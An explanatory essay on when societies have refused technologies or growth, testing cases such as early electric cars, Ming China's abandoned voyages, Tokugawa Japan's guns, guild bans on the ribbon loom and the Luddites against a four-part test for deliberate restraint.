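# When societies turn away from growth and technology: degrowth, anti-commercial backlashes and the question of choice

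## What counts as turning away from growth or from a technology?

Economic growth is a lasting rise in the goods and services a society produces, usually measured per person. It has been normal in industrial countries for about two centuries, and most governments now want to protect it. Yet people have sometimes held back an invention, closed an industry or doubted growth itself. Popular histories tell of Ming China ending its ocean voyages, Japan's shoguns giving up the gun and English textile workers breaking machines. Many people in rich countries lost their enthusiasm for growth around 1970, and people are now arguing over artificial intelligence. Some of the popular histories are wrong, and a few definitions are needed to tell which.

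### What growth is, and why it depends on technology

Max Roser's *What is economic growth?* (Our World in Data, 2021) defines growth as an increase in the quantity and quality of what a society produces. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of a country's yearly output, corrected for price changes and divided by its population. Because GDP is only a measure of growth, someone may reject it as a target and still want more and better goods.

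Roser uses books to show how technology raises output. A scribe needed about eight months to copy one Bible. Gutenberg's fifteenth-century printing press let one worker produce several books a day, and the price of a book fell from months of wages to hours of wages.

A single invention does not produce lasting growth. According to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in economics, income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly rose between the early fourteenth century and the start of the eighteenth, despite the printing press, the windmill and the heavy plough. Over the past 200 years it has grown by around 1.5% a year in both countries. In many industrial nations it has grown by almost 2% a year, which doubles incomes within a working life.

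The economic historian Joel Mokyr, one of the three prizewinners, attributes the change to knowledge. Earlier craftsmen knew that a thing worked but not why, so their improvements eventually stopped. Once science could explain why things worked, each discovery made the next one easier. Mokyr adds that growth needs skilled artisans who can turn designs into products, and a society open to change, because new technology creates losers who often try to stop it. The other two prizewinners, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, built a mathematical model of this conflict. In their model of "creative destruction", firms profit by making their rivals' products obsolete, which produces growth.

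Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, explains why ideas can go on raising income when machines alone cannot. One computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers, but any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year, and Jones attributes 1.3 percentage points of that since the 1950s to productivity, meaning growth that extra schooling, work and capital do not explain. Rising education accounts for another 0.5 points, a larger share of people in work for 0.2, and changes in the ratio of capital to output for none.

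Ideas cross borders, so a country that stops inventing can still grow by using other countries' inventions, while a country that refuses to use them cannot. The loss from a refusal can also be hard to see in national figures. The steam engine, electricity and the semiconductor did not lift American growth above its 2% trend, and Jones suggests that growth may have stayed on trend because a technology of that breadth arrived every few decades. A country that gave up one of them might see no immediate change in its growth rate, only slower growth some decades later.

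A technology is growth-oriented when people pursue it mainly because they expect it to raise output, trade or national power. Fracking is a clear case. So is a missile, which adds little to living standards but a good deal to a state's power. A vaccine that researchers develop mainly to save lives is not growth-oriented, though it may also raise output.

### Five situations that look alike

Lists of technologies that societies "turned down" tend to mix several kinds of event. Most of the examples here come from one of the longer lists, which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

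A ban is a rule, backed by some authority, against making or using something. Treaties imposing bans ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. A moratorium is a ban that the people imposing it mean to lift later.

A delay means that a technology arrives later than it might have. A delay need not involve any decision. The flying shuttle, a device that speeds the thread across the loom, appeared only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier.

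Abandonment after trial means building or testing a technology and then stopping. Under Project Westford, the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit as an artificial layer to reflect radio signals, then gave the scheme up. The reason for stopping matters, because dropping a device that does not work is ordinary engineering rather than a turn away from technology.

Non-adoption means only that people do not take up a technology. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The belief had the same effect as a ban, and a careless historian could easily record it as one.

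A slump is a fall in output that nobody chose. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates American recessions, and its *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A very deep fall can qualify even if it is short, so the NBER counts the collapse of February to April 2020.

One episode can pass through several of these conditions. A ban that collapses after ten years has delayed adoption, and a long enough delay is hard to tell from non-adoption.

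### A test for a real choice

A society has refused a technology by choice when four things are true:

1. It could have had the technology, with the knowledge and means of the time.
2. It had reason to want it.
3. Someone with the power to decide, such as a ruler, a parliament, a regulator or a guild, decided against it.
4. Whoever decided accepted a cost in doing so.

A decision that meets all four conditions is technological restraint. The flying shuttle does not meet the third, since nobody can turn down an idea that has not occurred to them, and neither do the English sawmills. The fourth condition excludes empty gestures, such as a state renouncing a weapon it never had any use for.

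The second condition is hard to judge because a technology can be worth more to its maker than to everyone else. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a firm with a slightly better product captures the whole profit of the firm it displaces. Economists call this "business stealing", and it can push research spending, and even growth, higher than is good for society. The model also includes an effect in the opposite direction, because later inventors build on old ideas without paying for them. Which effect is larger varies by market, but a company's eagerness for a technology is still weak evidence that the country had reason to want it.

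Evidence is usually thinnest on the first condition. Maas points out in the Verfassungsblog essay that weapons nobody built become obscure footnotes, and that later observers tend to assume they were never feasible. Historians would then undercount restraint. That seems right, but someone compiling a list of refusals can make the opposite mistake and count a project as a principled refusal when its engineers had lost hope of making it work.

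AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, uses a narrower category in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A "resisted technological temptation" is a case in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of downsides that would not directly affect them. These may be ethical objections, dangers to people who have no recourse, or risks that the decision-maker does not personally believe in. The researchers want to know when such concerns can outweigh a large incentive, because the answer may help predict whether anyone would hold back a dangerous AI system.

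The difference from the four-part test lies in the motive. A ruler who forbids a weapon because it might arm his own rivals passes the four-part test and fails AI Impacts' definition. So does a town that refuses a nuclear reactor out of fear for its own safety. The town's case also turns on whom one takes the decider to be. If it is the national government, sitting far away, then the danger falls on other people and the same refusal becomes a resisted temptation. Nuclear power in some countries is in fact one of the three cases that the group has investigated for AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and the explanation given there is local opposition that grew into a national movement. (The others are geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and vaccine trials in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose.)

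AI Impacts' definition is better for asking whether conscience can restrain the pursuit of profit. But it excludes too much for a history of refusals, because people who gave something up have often feared for themselves and for others at the same time, and historians can seldom separate the two motives from the records.

The lists also differ over motive. Maas counts Excalibur, a proposed American missile defence in space, among the projects that the United States declined over risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it separately from its resisted temptations, among "other notable failures" to pursue a technology out of self-interest. AI Impacts has not investigated the case and Maas mentions it only in passing, so neither classification should carry much weight.

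### A hard case: the early electric car

In 1900 petrol, electric and steam cars competed in the United States. Petrol cars made up only about 20% of production that year, as the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen recount in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. A decade later they dominated. Maas lists the episode as a delay due to local cultural preferences, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring.

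One reader of the list found this explanation deeply implausible and blamed batteries, whose average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that the two explanations cannot be separated, because electric cars seemed feminine as a result of technical facts, namely that they made shorter journeys and needed no hand-cranking.

*The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) examines more than 36,000 passenger-car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942. It finds that electric cars were more expensive than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and that in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. Their main handicap was the electricity supply. Private utilities saw no profit in serving households, and in the early 1930s most homes still had poor electricity or none, so makers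 of electric cars could do business only in urban areas. Manufacturers chose an engine type under the conditions of the early 1900s. By the 1910s the industry was locked in, meaning that early choices had made alternatives too costly to adopt, and the later spread of the grid did not reverse the outcome.

Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated the American grid spreading at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years sooner. This tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in metropolitan areas. They think the most likely result would have been a divided system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that electric cars might have reached 68–79% of the market if the grid had come 20 years earlier.

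The battery explanation is still plausible, because electric cars' 90-mile range dates from the 1910s, when petrol had already won. Before then, the Electric Vehicle Company planned a fleet of 12,000 cabs and put about 2,000 into service. According to the Richmond Fed, their batteries weighed a ton and needed replacing after each trip. The company defaulted in 1907. The historian David Kirsch thinks people may have blamed the technology unfairly, and the press at the time did describe the company as a failing business, but the batteries were a real drawback.

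Whether America could have had the electric car depends on what one imagines changing. If buyers' tastes had been different but the grid and batteries the same, electric cars would probably still have lost outside the cities. If the grid had come twenty years sooner, they might have taken most of the market, so in that case the country could have had them. If they needed a much better battery, the country could not have had them, because nobody then knew how to make one. The grid simulation is the best evidence available, but it changes only the grid, and an America that had wired its farms by 1915 would have differed in other ways too.

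Even on the assumption most favorable to Maas's reading, the third condition fails. Utilities decided not to wire unprofitable homes, and the federal government made no broad commitment to universal electricity supply until the New Deal of the 1930s, but those were decisions about electricity, while cars were chosen by individual buyers. It is also very unlikely that anyone considered carbon dioxide emissions, the harm that matters most today. The early electric car is therefore a case of non-adoption followed by lock-in, not refusal.

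### Turning away from growth itself

A society can also give up growth as a goal. Four terms are in use here, and writers often run them together:

- Post-growth is the wide view that policy should aim at wellbeing directly, whether or not output grows.
- A steady-state economy is one that holds its use of resources stable at a fairly low, sustainable level.
- Degrowth is a planned, fairly shared reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, through which its advocates hope to cut environmental damage while keeping people well.
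- A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that nobody planned.

In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) use "post-growth" as an umbrella term for both the steady state and degrowth. They regard a lower GDP as a probable outcome of using far fewer resources, but not as the aim. In *Defining degrowth*, Parrique (2025) complains that critics miss this distinction when they call degrowth a "centrally planned recession" or the pursuit of negative growth.

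The complaint is partly fair. Degrowth differs from a slump because it is deliberate and shares out the burden. But advocates who expect output to fall and still support degrowth have accepted that fall as a drawback, and critics are entitled to ask how large it would be.

The Economics Observatory asks whether a fall in output that follows from a society's own decisions, such as a decision to invest less, is a planned reduction or an unintended consequence. Under the four-part test, the answer depends on whether the people who cut investment foresaw the fall and accepted it. But a fall that was foreseen and accepted is not necessarily a turn away from growth. In 2020 many governments knowingly accepted a drop in output when they closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19, but they meant to restore growth as soon as they could.

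## Did Ming China and Tokugawa Japan choose to turn back?

Writers who believe that a society can give up a technology usually cite Ming China or Tokugawa Japan. Historians have found that China did decide to turn back, though the decision was narrower than the story suggests, and that there is very little truth in the Japanese story. In the Chinese story, the Ming sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, then broke up the ships and abandoned the sea. In the Japanese story, the country adopted guns in the sixteenth century, became expert with them, and then went back to the sword for more than two hundred years.

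### How the voyages stopped

Zheng He, a Muslim eunuch who served Yongle, the third emperor of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), led seven expeditions to Southeast Asia, India and the coast of East Africa between 1405 and 1433. The first fleet had 317 ships, and each expedition took between 20,000 and 32,000 men, according to Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*. According to a reference article from EBSCO, Yongle's chief aim was to assert Chinese superiority and open relations with foreign rulers, rather than to explore.

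The court stopped the voyages three times before they ended for good. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) traces the dispute over them through the court's official chronicle. In the spring of 1421, lightning set fire to three new palace halls in Beijing. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism, and they told him that the voyages were draining the country. He ordered an end to the voyages and to the building of seagoing ships, but he also imprisoned leading critics, and early in 1424 he revived the voyages.

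Yongle died that summer. His son Hongxi, who owed his throne to the officials' support, promised in his first decree to end the voyages, but he lived less than a year. The next emperor, Xuande, was more like his grandfather Yongle and revived the voyages in 1430, straight after the death of the minister Xia Yuanji. Xia had run the empire's finances for three decades, and Yongle had jailed him for his opposition. The seventh fleet sailed in 1431.

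In 1435 the emperor Xuande died and left the throne to a boy of eight. Officials ruled in the child's name and made it hard for any later emperor to resume the voyages. They abolished the office that commanded the seagoing ships and dismissed its troops. They had ships broken up or rebuilt as fast boats unfit for the deep sea, and moved the marines to hauling tax grain along inland waterways. They cancelled most government orders for silk, porcelain and ironware so that the court would stop producing goods for export. When the emperor Chenghua (reigned 1465–1487) asked about sending new fleets, senior officials had the records of Zheng He's voyages destroyed.

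The breaking-up of the fleet is the most vivid part of the popular story, but it has some of the thinnest evidence. The chronicle records it only in Zhejiang province, and Siu infers a wider campaign from that. Because the archives are lost, nobody can now draw up proper financial accounts for the voyages, which matters because the argument over why they ended is largely about money.

### Who paid and who kept the proceeds

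Historians have usually explained the end of the voyages by their enormous cost. Siu also gives a financial explanation, but focuses on who was paying. Ming taxes went into treasuries that the palace and the ministries shared. The emperor had the final say over spending, though in practice he consulted his ministers. This worked under the first emperor, who was as thrifty as his officials. But Yongle needed far more revenue because he was building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal and fighting the Mongols.

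The voyages let the emperor bypass the ministries. He put eunuchs in charge of both the treasuries and the fleets, and issued edicts that let the commanders draw money and goods directly. The returning ships' cargo went into stores that the eunuchs controlled, and officials could get access to it only with the emperor's permission. The ministries therefore bore the costs while the emperor kept the proceeds for his other projects. To pay for the voyages, officials diverted money from disaster relief, roads and irrigation. They also printed paper money and imposed extra levies.

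Siu concedes that the voyages used a fairly small share of the budget, but the precedent alarmed officials, since an emperor who spends without having to raise the money has little reason to stop. Their conduct after 1435 fits this reading well, because contempt for foreign trade alone would not have required the measures they adopted. They audited the palace in the month they gained control, and soon took the treasuries from the eunuchs. In 1436 they used an order in the boy emperor's name to claim three million catties (roughly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood, a dyewood, from the eunuch in charge at Nanjing. The same year they restricted the emperor to a fund of his own, which they supplied by converting 15% of the tax grain into silver. In 1442 the court founded a separate national silver vault under the Ministry of Revenue.

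Siu's claim that the voyages made money is weakly supported. It rests on an estimate from Siu's own research, then unpublished, that the court resold pepper at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900%. That figure leaves out the cost of the ships, the crews and the gifts to foreign rulers, so the usual view that the court lost money may still be right. The fiscal explanation holds either way, because it requires only that the ministries paid and did not share in the returns.

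### The Mongols and Confucian disdain for trade

The Mongol threat on the northern frontier, which some historians say forced the court to end the voyages, better explains why nobody revived them. Officials began winding up the fleet in 1435, and the Mongols did not capture the Zhengtong emperor until 1449. Zhengtong had come to the throne as a boy, but by then he had grown up and taken an interest in overseas contacts, ordering new ships for foreign envoys and sending missions to Sumatra and to Champa, in what is now Vietnam. His capture ended these efforts. The Mongol threat may also have helped end the original voyages, since Yongle's five campaigns against the Mongols competed with the fleets for money.

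The best-known cultural explanation comes from the economic historian David Landes. In *Why Europe and the West?* (2006), he accepts that contingent political events played a part but argues that the abandonment fundamentally reflected the values and structures of Chinese society. He describes a state that disapproved of private enrichment, saw sea trade as a distraction from imperial business and wanted its people to stay put. By contrast, he credits Vasco da Gama's arrival in the Indian Ocean in 1498 to decades of deliberate Portuguese work on navigation.

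This is partly right. The first Ming emperor threatened to execute anyone who left China without permission and then returned. But Yongle strictly enforced the ban on private sailing while he sent out the great fleets, and Siu thinks he did so partly to protect the court's monopoly on overseas trade. The same court also launched, halted and relaunched the voyages within thirty years, depending on who held power, and slowly changing values don't easily explain that.

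The cultural explanation also fits badly with what happened to private sailing. In 1431 Xuande refused a request from Zhejiang to let coastal people fish at sea. In 1437, with officials in charge, the court granted the same request from another coastal region. The officials restricted official trade by cutting the size and frequency of foreign missions, but they were no longer guarding a state monopoly against private sailors. Landes's larger question is why China did not build on early inventions such as its thirteenth-century power-driven spinning machine, and the end of the voyages is weak evidence for any answer to it.

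### Private trade and the crackdown of 1550

Fishing rights were largely a cover for trading abroad, and most of the smuggling groups the government caught included local officials or military officers. Piracy also grew. In 1449 a rebel leader, Huang Xiaoyang, gathered more than 300 seagoing ships and besieged the port of Guangzhou for months, and the court reissued the sailing ban. Coastal governments kept weakening it. They got coastal shipping legalized in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472, and between the 1490s and the 1510s officials persuaded the court to let foreign merchants trade in Guangdong. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean shipwrecked on the Chinese coast in 1488, described merchants who sailed abroad constantly and sold foreign goods in public. Chinese overseas trade was therefore growing in the decades when China is popularly said to have turned away from the sea.

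The ban was still law, and around 1550 the government began to enforce it. Its forces destroyed some 1,200 boats, according to the Independent Institute's *What Can We Learn From 16th Century Pirates?*. Officials also grouped households in tens, and if one person traded illegally, all ten households faced execution.

Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested whether this crackdown turned merchants into pirates. They counted the pirate attacks that the court chronicle records in 33 coastal prefectures (districts ranking below a province) for every year from 1371 to 1640. Eleven of the prefectures were centres of silk, the good that foreign buyers most wanted. If suppressing trade caused piracy, attacks should have risen most in the silk centres, and only during the crackdown. The crackdown ended in 1567, when a new emperor legalised trade with every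 country except Japan. Kung and Ma allowed for lasting differences between prefectures, for anything that affected the whole coast in a given year, and for famine, population density, naval garrisons and offshore islands, where pirates could shelter.

After nearly two centuries of isolated attacks, the number jumped to about 30 a year. From 1550, attacks on each silk centre rose by about 1.3 a year more than attacks on other prefectures, and the difference vanished after 1567. (The abstract describes a rise "1.3 times greater", but the estimate is a number of attacks, not a ratio.) The result held with old ports or the share of people living in towns as the measure of a place's promise for trade, and with a different historian's list of attacks.

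This is good evidence that the ban caused much of the piracy, especially as silk centres had seen no more attacks than other places until 1551. The fall after 1567 is harder to interpret, because imperial armies also fought the pirates in the same rich districts in the 1550s and 1560s and may have caused some of the decline that Kung and Ma attribute to legal trade. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, names both the ban and a shortage of circulating money as main causes of the growth of Chinese piracy.

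The end of the voyages only partly qualifies as a refusal under the four-part test. China could clearly have gone on sending fleets, and people with the power to decide chose not to. It is doubtful that the country had reason to want the voyages, because the returns, in prestige and in revenue, went mainly to the emperor. The fourth condition, accepting a cost, is the weakest match, because the officials who stopped the voyages were cutting an expense and the palace bore most of the loss. The officials ended a state programme, while Chinese merchants went on sailing. The crackdown of 1550 meets the conditions more easily, since the court suppressed a trade that it could have taxed and that many coastal people lived on. But the court was refusing trade rather than a technology, and it gave up the crackdown after 17 years.

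### Did Japan give up the gun?

The Japanese story, at least in English, comes largely from one short book, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder, to Japan in 1543, during long civil wars. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and twenty years later Japan could land 40,000 in Korea.

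*A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of Perrin's book, summarises his account of what came next. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, resented peasants who could be dangerous opponents after a little training. From 1603 the ruling class therefore made gun manufacture a government monopoly and allowed only a tiny output, until people stopped using guns altogether. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

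Perrin concluded that people can control technology and that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life. Watt, a historian, doubted the first conclusion because Japan was a closed feudal society enjoying a long peace, and he could not see how the episode proved the second. But he accepted Perrin's facts, which turned out to be a larger problem than the conclusions.

Japanese historians have disputed Perrin's account since the 1980s, and Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) brings their findings together. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan, did order villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. But the next article of the order mentioned only swords, and officials mostly collected blades. One list from Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. The purpose was to distinguish warriors, who wore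 swords as a badge of rank, from everyone else. Farmers used guns to keep boars out of their crops.

Villagers kept their guns throughout the Tokugawa period (1603–1868), when shoguns of the Tokugawa family ruled Japan through regional lords. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, one lord's territory, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The mountain villages of Shiiba had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors owned 200. Perrin dated the abandonment of the gun to 1637, when a major rebellion broke out in the south-west. Afterwards, a lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his domain, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

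The usual estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation across the whole country. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, notes that this figure is based on the size of the samurai population, so the true number may have been far higher. If villagers elsewhere had anything like five guns for every one held by their lords' warriors, as in Matsumoto, it was far higher. Villagers did not always keep their guns, however. A breakdown that seems to come from the same Matsumoto survey lists 1,040 guns, of which inspectors confiscated 500. The rest were 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence.

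The Japanese did largely give up shooting at one another. In 1610 the shogun's government threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal bargain in which lords seldom fired on protesters, for fear of losing their legitimacy, and protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals. Villages policed their own guns too, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. Howell argues that people saw guns as farm tools for much of the period, and that guns became unmistakably weapons only from the 1840s, when masterless samurai and other armed outsiders alarmed the countryside.

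Perrin's readers wrongly concluded that Tokugawa Japan had no guns, when it had many guns but few shootings. American campaigners on both sides of the gun control debate have repeated the mistake. Guns are scarce in Japan today much more because of the Allied occupation after 1945, which ordered the government to disarm civilians, than because of Tokugawa policy. The authorities had collected 384,212 hunting rifles by the end of March 1946.

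### What the shogunate did restrict

Perrin was right that the government controlled the gun trade and that output eventually fell. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, on Lake Biwa, the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Its smiths could not work in other provinces, share their methods or sell guns without first reporting to the government in Edo (now Tokyo). The government later paid them a stipend even when they made nothing, so that they would not look for other customers. Many regional lords had fought against the Tokugawa, who did not want them to rearm.

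The monopoly was either evaded or replaced by licences, because Sakai, a port near Osaka, was soon making thousands of guns. Its output rose from about 290 a year in the 1620s to 3,883 in 1653, and was still about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Production therefore peaked a generation after the Japanese had supposedly stopped using guns. It then collapsed, though by how much is unclear. Published figures for Sakai around 1700 include both about 500 guns a year and fewer than 50, and both are attributed to the same Japanese study. The higher figure is more believable because Sakai still had 67 gunsmiths in 1695, who would have made less than one gun each a year at the lower figure. Smiths could also live on repairs, however, so the lower figure is still possible. By 1715 only about 20 gunsmiths remained.

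The figures for Nagahama are 53 large and 334 small guns for 1625–73, and 34 large and 250 small ones for 1706–14. These are probably yearly orders, though some writers take them as totals for each whole period. As totals, they would mean that 44 gunsmith families made about eight guns a year between them in the earlier period. If they are yearly orders, Nagahama's decline was much gentler than Sakai's.

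Peace explains much of the fall in gun orders. Japan had no serious civil war between the rising of 1637–38 and the end of the shogunate, and families could hand down a gun used only on boars, along with its licence. Rules mattered too, since production fell most sharply after the shogunate tightened controls around Edo in 1657 and extended them to the whole country in the 1680s. But licensed output overstates the decline, because some villagers bought unregistered "hidden guns" from clandestine makers.

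Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls of instruction between 1608 and 1621, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a gun salute, so the popular story that warriors came to despise the gun is wrong. But improvement nearly stopped. The Japanese knew from 1643 of the flintlock, which strikes its own spark and needs no burning cord. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study. Warriors now wanted guns mainly for ceremony and sport, villagers wanted them for the fields, and the matchlock was good enough for both.

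Japan's near-isolation removed another reason to improve. In the 1630s the shogunate shut out the Portuguese, and it soon confined the Dutch to Dejima, a small island at Nagasaki. Trade went on with the Chinese, the Koreans, the Ryukyu islanders and the Ainu in the north, so the country was never sealed. But the policy kept unreliable lords from buying arms abroad, and Japan fought no foreign war for two centuries.

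The gun in Japan does not meet the third condition of the four-part test, because no ruler decided against it. The Japanese did not adopt the flintlock because they were at peace and had little reason to want it. The limits on gun-making come closer to technological restraint, because the shogunate decided to keep a useful weapon from its rivals and paid idle gunsmiths as part of that effort. Isolation meets all four conditions. The shogunate could have had more foreign trade but gave it up for its own security.

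The full consequences came much later. In 1842 the scholar Sakuma Shōzan judged Edo's coastal defences poor. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with the weapons they had. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the regional lords arm themselves, which it had spent two and a half centuries trying to prevent. Chōshū and Satsuma, domains whose lords it had never fully trusted, led the forces that overthrew it in 1868.

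## Did guilds and machine-breakers slow industrialisation?

The Ming court and the shogunate restricted trade and weapons largely to protect their own power or revenue. In Europe the pressure for restrictions often came from workers whose livelihoods were threatened by machines. They asked the authorities to ban the machines, and when the authorities did not, some workers broke them. This resistance delayed certain machines in some places, sometimes for generations, but there is little evidence that it slowed industrialisation as a whole.

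### The ribbon loom

A craft guild was an association of the independent craftsmen in one trade and one locality. According to Ogilvie's *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, the purpose of every guild was to obtain from the authorities an exclusive right to practise its trade. So when a new machine appeared, guild members were already used to petitioning their rulers.

One such machine was the ribbon loom, which weavers in the Netherlands or Germany developed around 1600. It eventually made sixteen or twenty ribbons at a time, where an ordinary loom made one, and a boy with no training in weaving could work some versions. An Italian book of 1636 describes the city council of Danzig suppressing an early model and having its inventor secretly strangled or drowned, for fear that the loom would impoverish the city's workers. The story is second-hand and concerns events some fifty years earlier,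 so the murder may be a legend.

The bans themselves are better documented. Around 1621, weavers in Leiden rioted and complained until the magistrates prohibited the loom. The States-General, the central assembly of the Dutch Republic, restricted its use in 1623, renewed the restrictions in 1639 and 1648, and loosened them in 1661. In Germany, weavers and the councils of Augsburg and Cologne asked the Count of Hanau to seek a ban throughout the Holy Roman Empire. The emperor issued one in 1685, and a later emperor, Charles VI, renewed it in 1719. Saxony issued its own ban in 1720.

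The loom spread anyway. The government of the Spanish Netherlands banned it in 1664 and complained in the decree about ribbons smuggled in from Vianen and Culemborg. In London, silk merchants and the larger master weavers introduced the loom although small masters and journeymen opposed it. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, weavers in Basel rebuilt a loom from Haarlem around 1670, which gave them an advantage over French competitors. Cottage weavers in the surrounding countryside worked the looms.

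Rulers then began to support the loom rather than oppose it. The king of Prussia paid for a Dutch loom at Charlottenburg in 1718 or 1728 (accounts differ). Saxony lifted its ban in 1765, on the grounds that conditions had changed and other German states had dropped theirs. It also offered weavers fifty thalers for every new loom that could make twelve to fifteen silk ribbons at once.

The Saxon ban, which lasted 45 years, meets the four-part test for a real refusal. Saxons could have had the loom and had reason to want it, since it made ribbons more cheaply. The government decided against it and accepted the disadvantage of leaving the cheaper method to foreign competitors.

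### How much harm guild bans did

Historians disagree about whether such bans mattered much. The economic historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds helped technology, by training skilled workers, more than they hindered it. In his view, many of the techniques guilds opposed were harmful or untested, and people could get round the rules. The historian Reinhold Reith thought the benefits of the ribbon loom in particular were mostly exaggerated.

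Ogilvie replies that a guild would not have spent money fighting a useless device. This argument is convincing for the ribbon loom, which people smuggled, copied and eventually subsidised. It is less convincing for the early fulling mills, which pounded cloth to thicken it. Clothmakers resisted these mills in the thirteenth century because they damaged fine fabrics, and the opposition faded once the mills improved.

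Ogilvie also points out that working illegally or emigrating costs money, so a ban that some people evade still deters others. Ogilvie studied Württemberg, in south-west Germany, and its industry in worsted, a light woollen cloth. The prince invited a merchant to introduce French and Dutch techniques there, but between 1619 and 1621 the local guilds were so hostile that he left and refused to return. The guilds survived for centuries, protected from competition by trade barriers and transport costs. The West Riding of Yorkshire, which had almost no guilds, had the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe.

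The comparison is suggestive, though Yorkshire differed from Württemberg in many ways besides its guilds. In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of the ribbon loom, Pfister (2008) accepts that guilds sometimes opposed new techniques but warns against generalising. Most continental governments abolished guilds for political reasons, so the guilds' disappearance around the time factories arrived does not show that one caused the other. Pfister adds that guild training supplied skills that helped the loom to spread, even where guild members resisted it.

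Guild members also disagreed. In a chapter on Venice in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400–1800* (edited by Epstein and Prak, 2008), Francesca Trivellato finds that merchants usually favoured labour-saving changes while skilled artisans opposed them, so a guild's position depended partly on which group controlled it. There is good evidence that guilds held back particular towns and trades, but they did not keep useful machines out of Europe.

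### The Luddites

By the early nineteenth century English workers could no longer expect the authorities to ban a machine. The croppers of Yorkshire raised the nap on woollen cloth and sheared it smooth. An old law protected their work by prohibiting the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap, but Parliament repealed it in 1809 along with other old rules on the woollen trade.

The Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Their first target was the stocking frame, a knitting machine invented more than two hundred years earlier, on which the knitters themselves earned their living. They objected to employers who cut rates of pay, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings out of cut and sewn cloth. They often left other employers' frames alone. In about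 a year they broke roughly a thousand frames.

As the movement spread north in 1812, Yorkshire croppers attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which did replace their labour, and crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms. The popular picture of the Luddites as enemies of new machinery fits these two groups much better than it fits the Nottinghamshire knitters.

The government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, despite Lord Byron's speech against the bill in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for murdering a mill owner, attacking a mill and robbing houses, all of which were capital crimes before the new law. Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation in 1814. In 1816 the Luddites made their last large attack, on John Heathcoat's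 lace factory at Loughborough, and Heathcoat moved his business to Devon. Parliament restored the death penalty for frame-breaking in 1817.

The knitters also tried lawful means. A bill they promoted in 1812 to regulate their trade passed the House of Commons but failed in the Lords. The croppers fared no better. According to figures from the time, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, when about a third of its croppers had no work at all. Luddism may have delayed individual mill owners, but it did not keep the machines out of Yorkshire.

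### What caused the Swing riots?

The largest wave of unrest in English history took place on farms in 1830–32. Rioters sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", burned barns, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a flail and earned up to half their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and more farmers bought them. Historians have blamed the riots on the machines, but also on bad harvests, the poor-relief system, Irish immigration and enclosure, which turned common land into private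 farmland.

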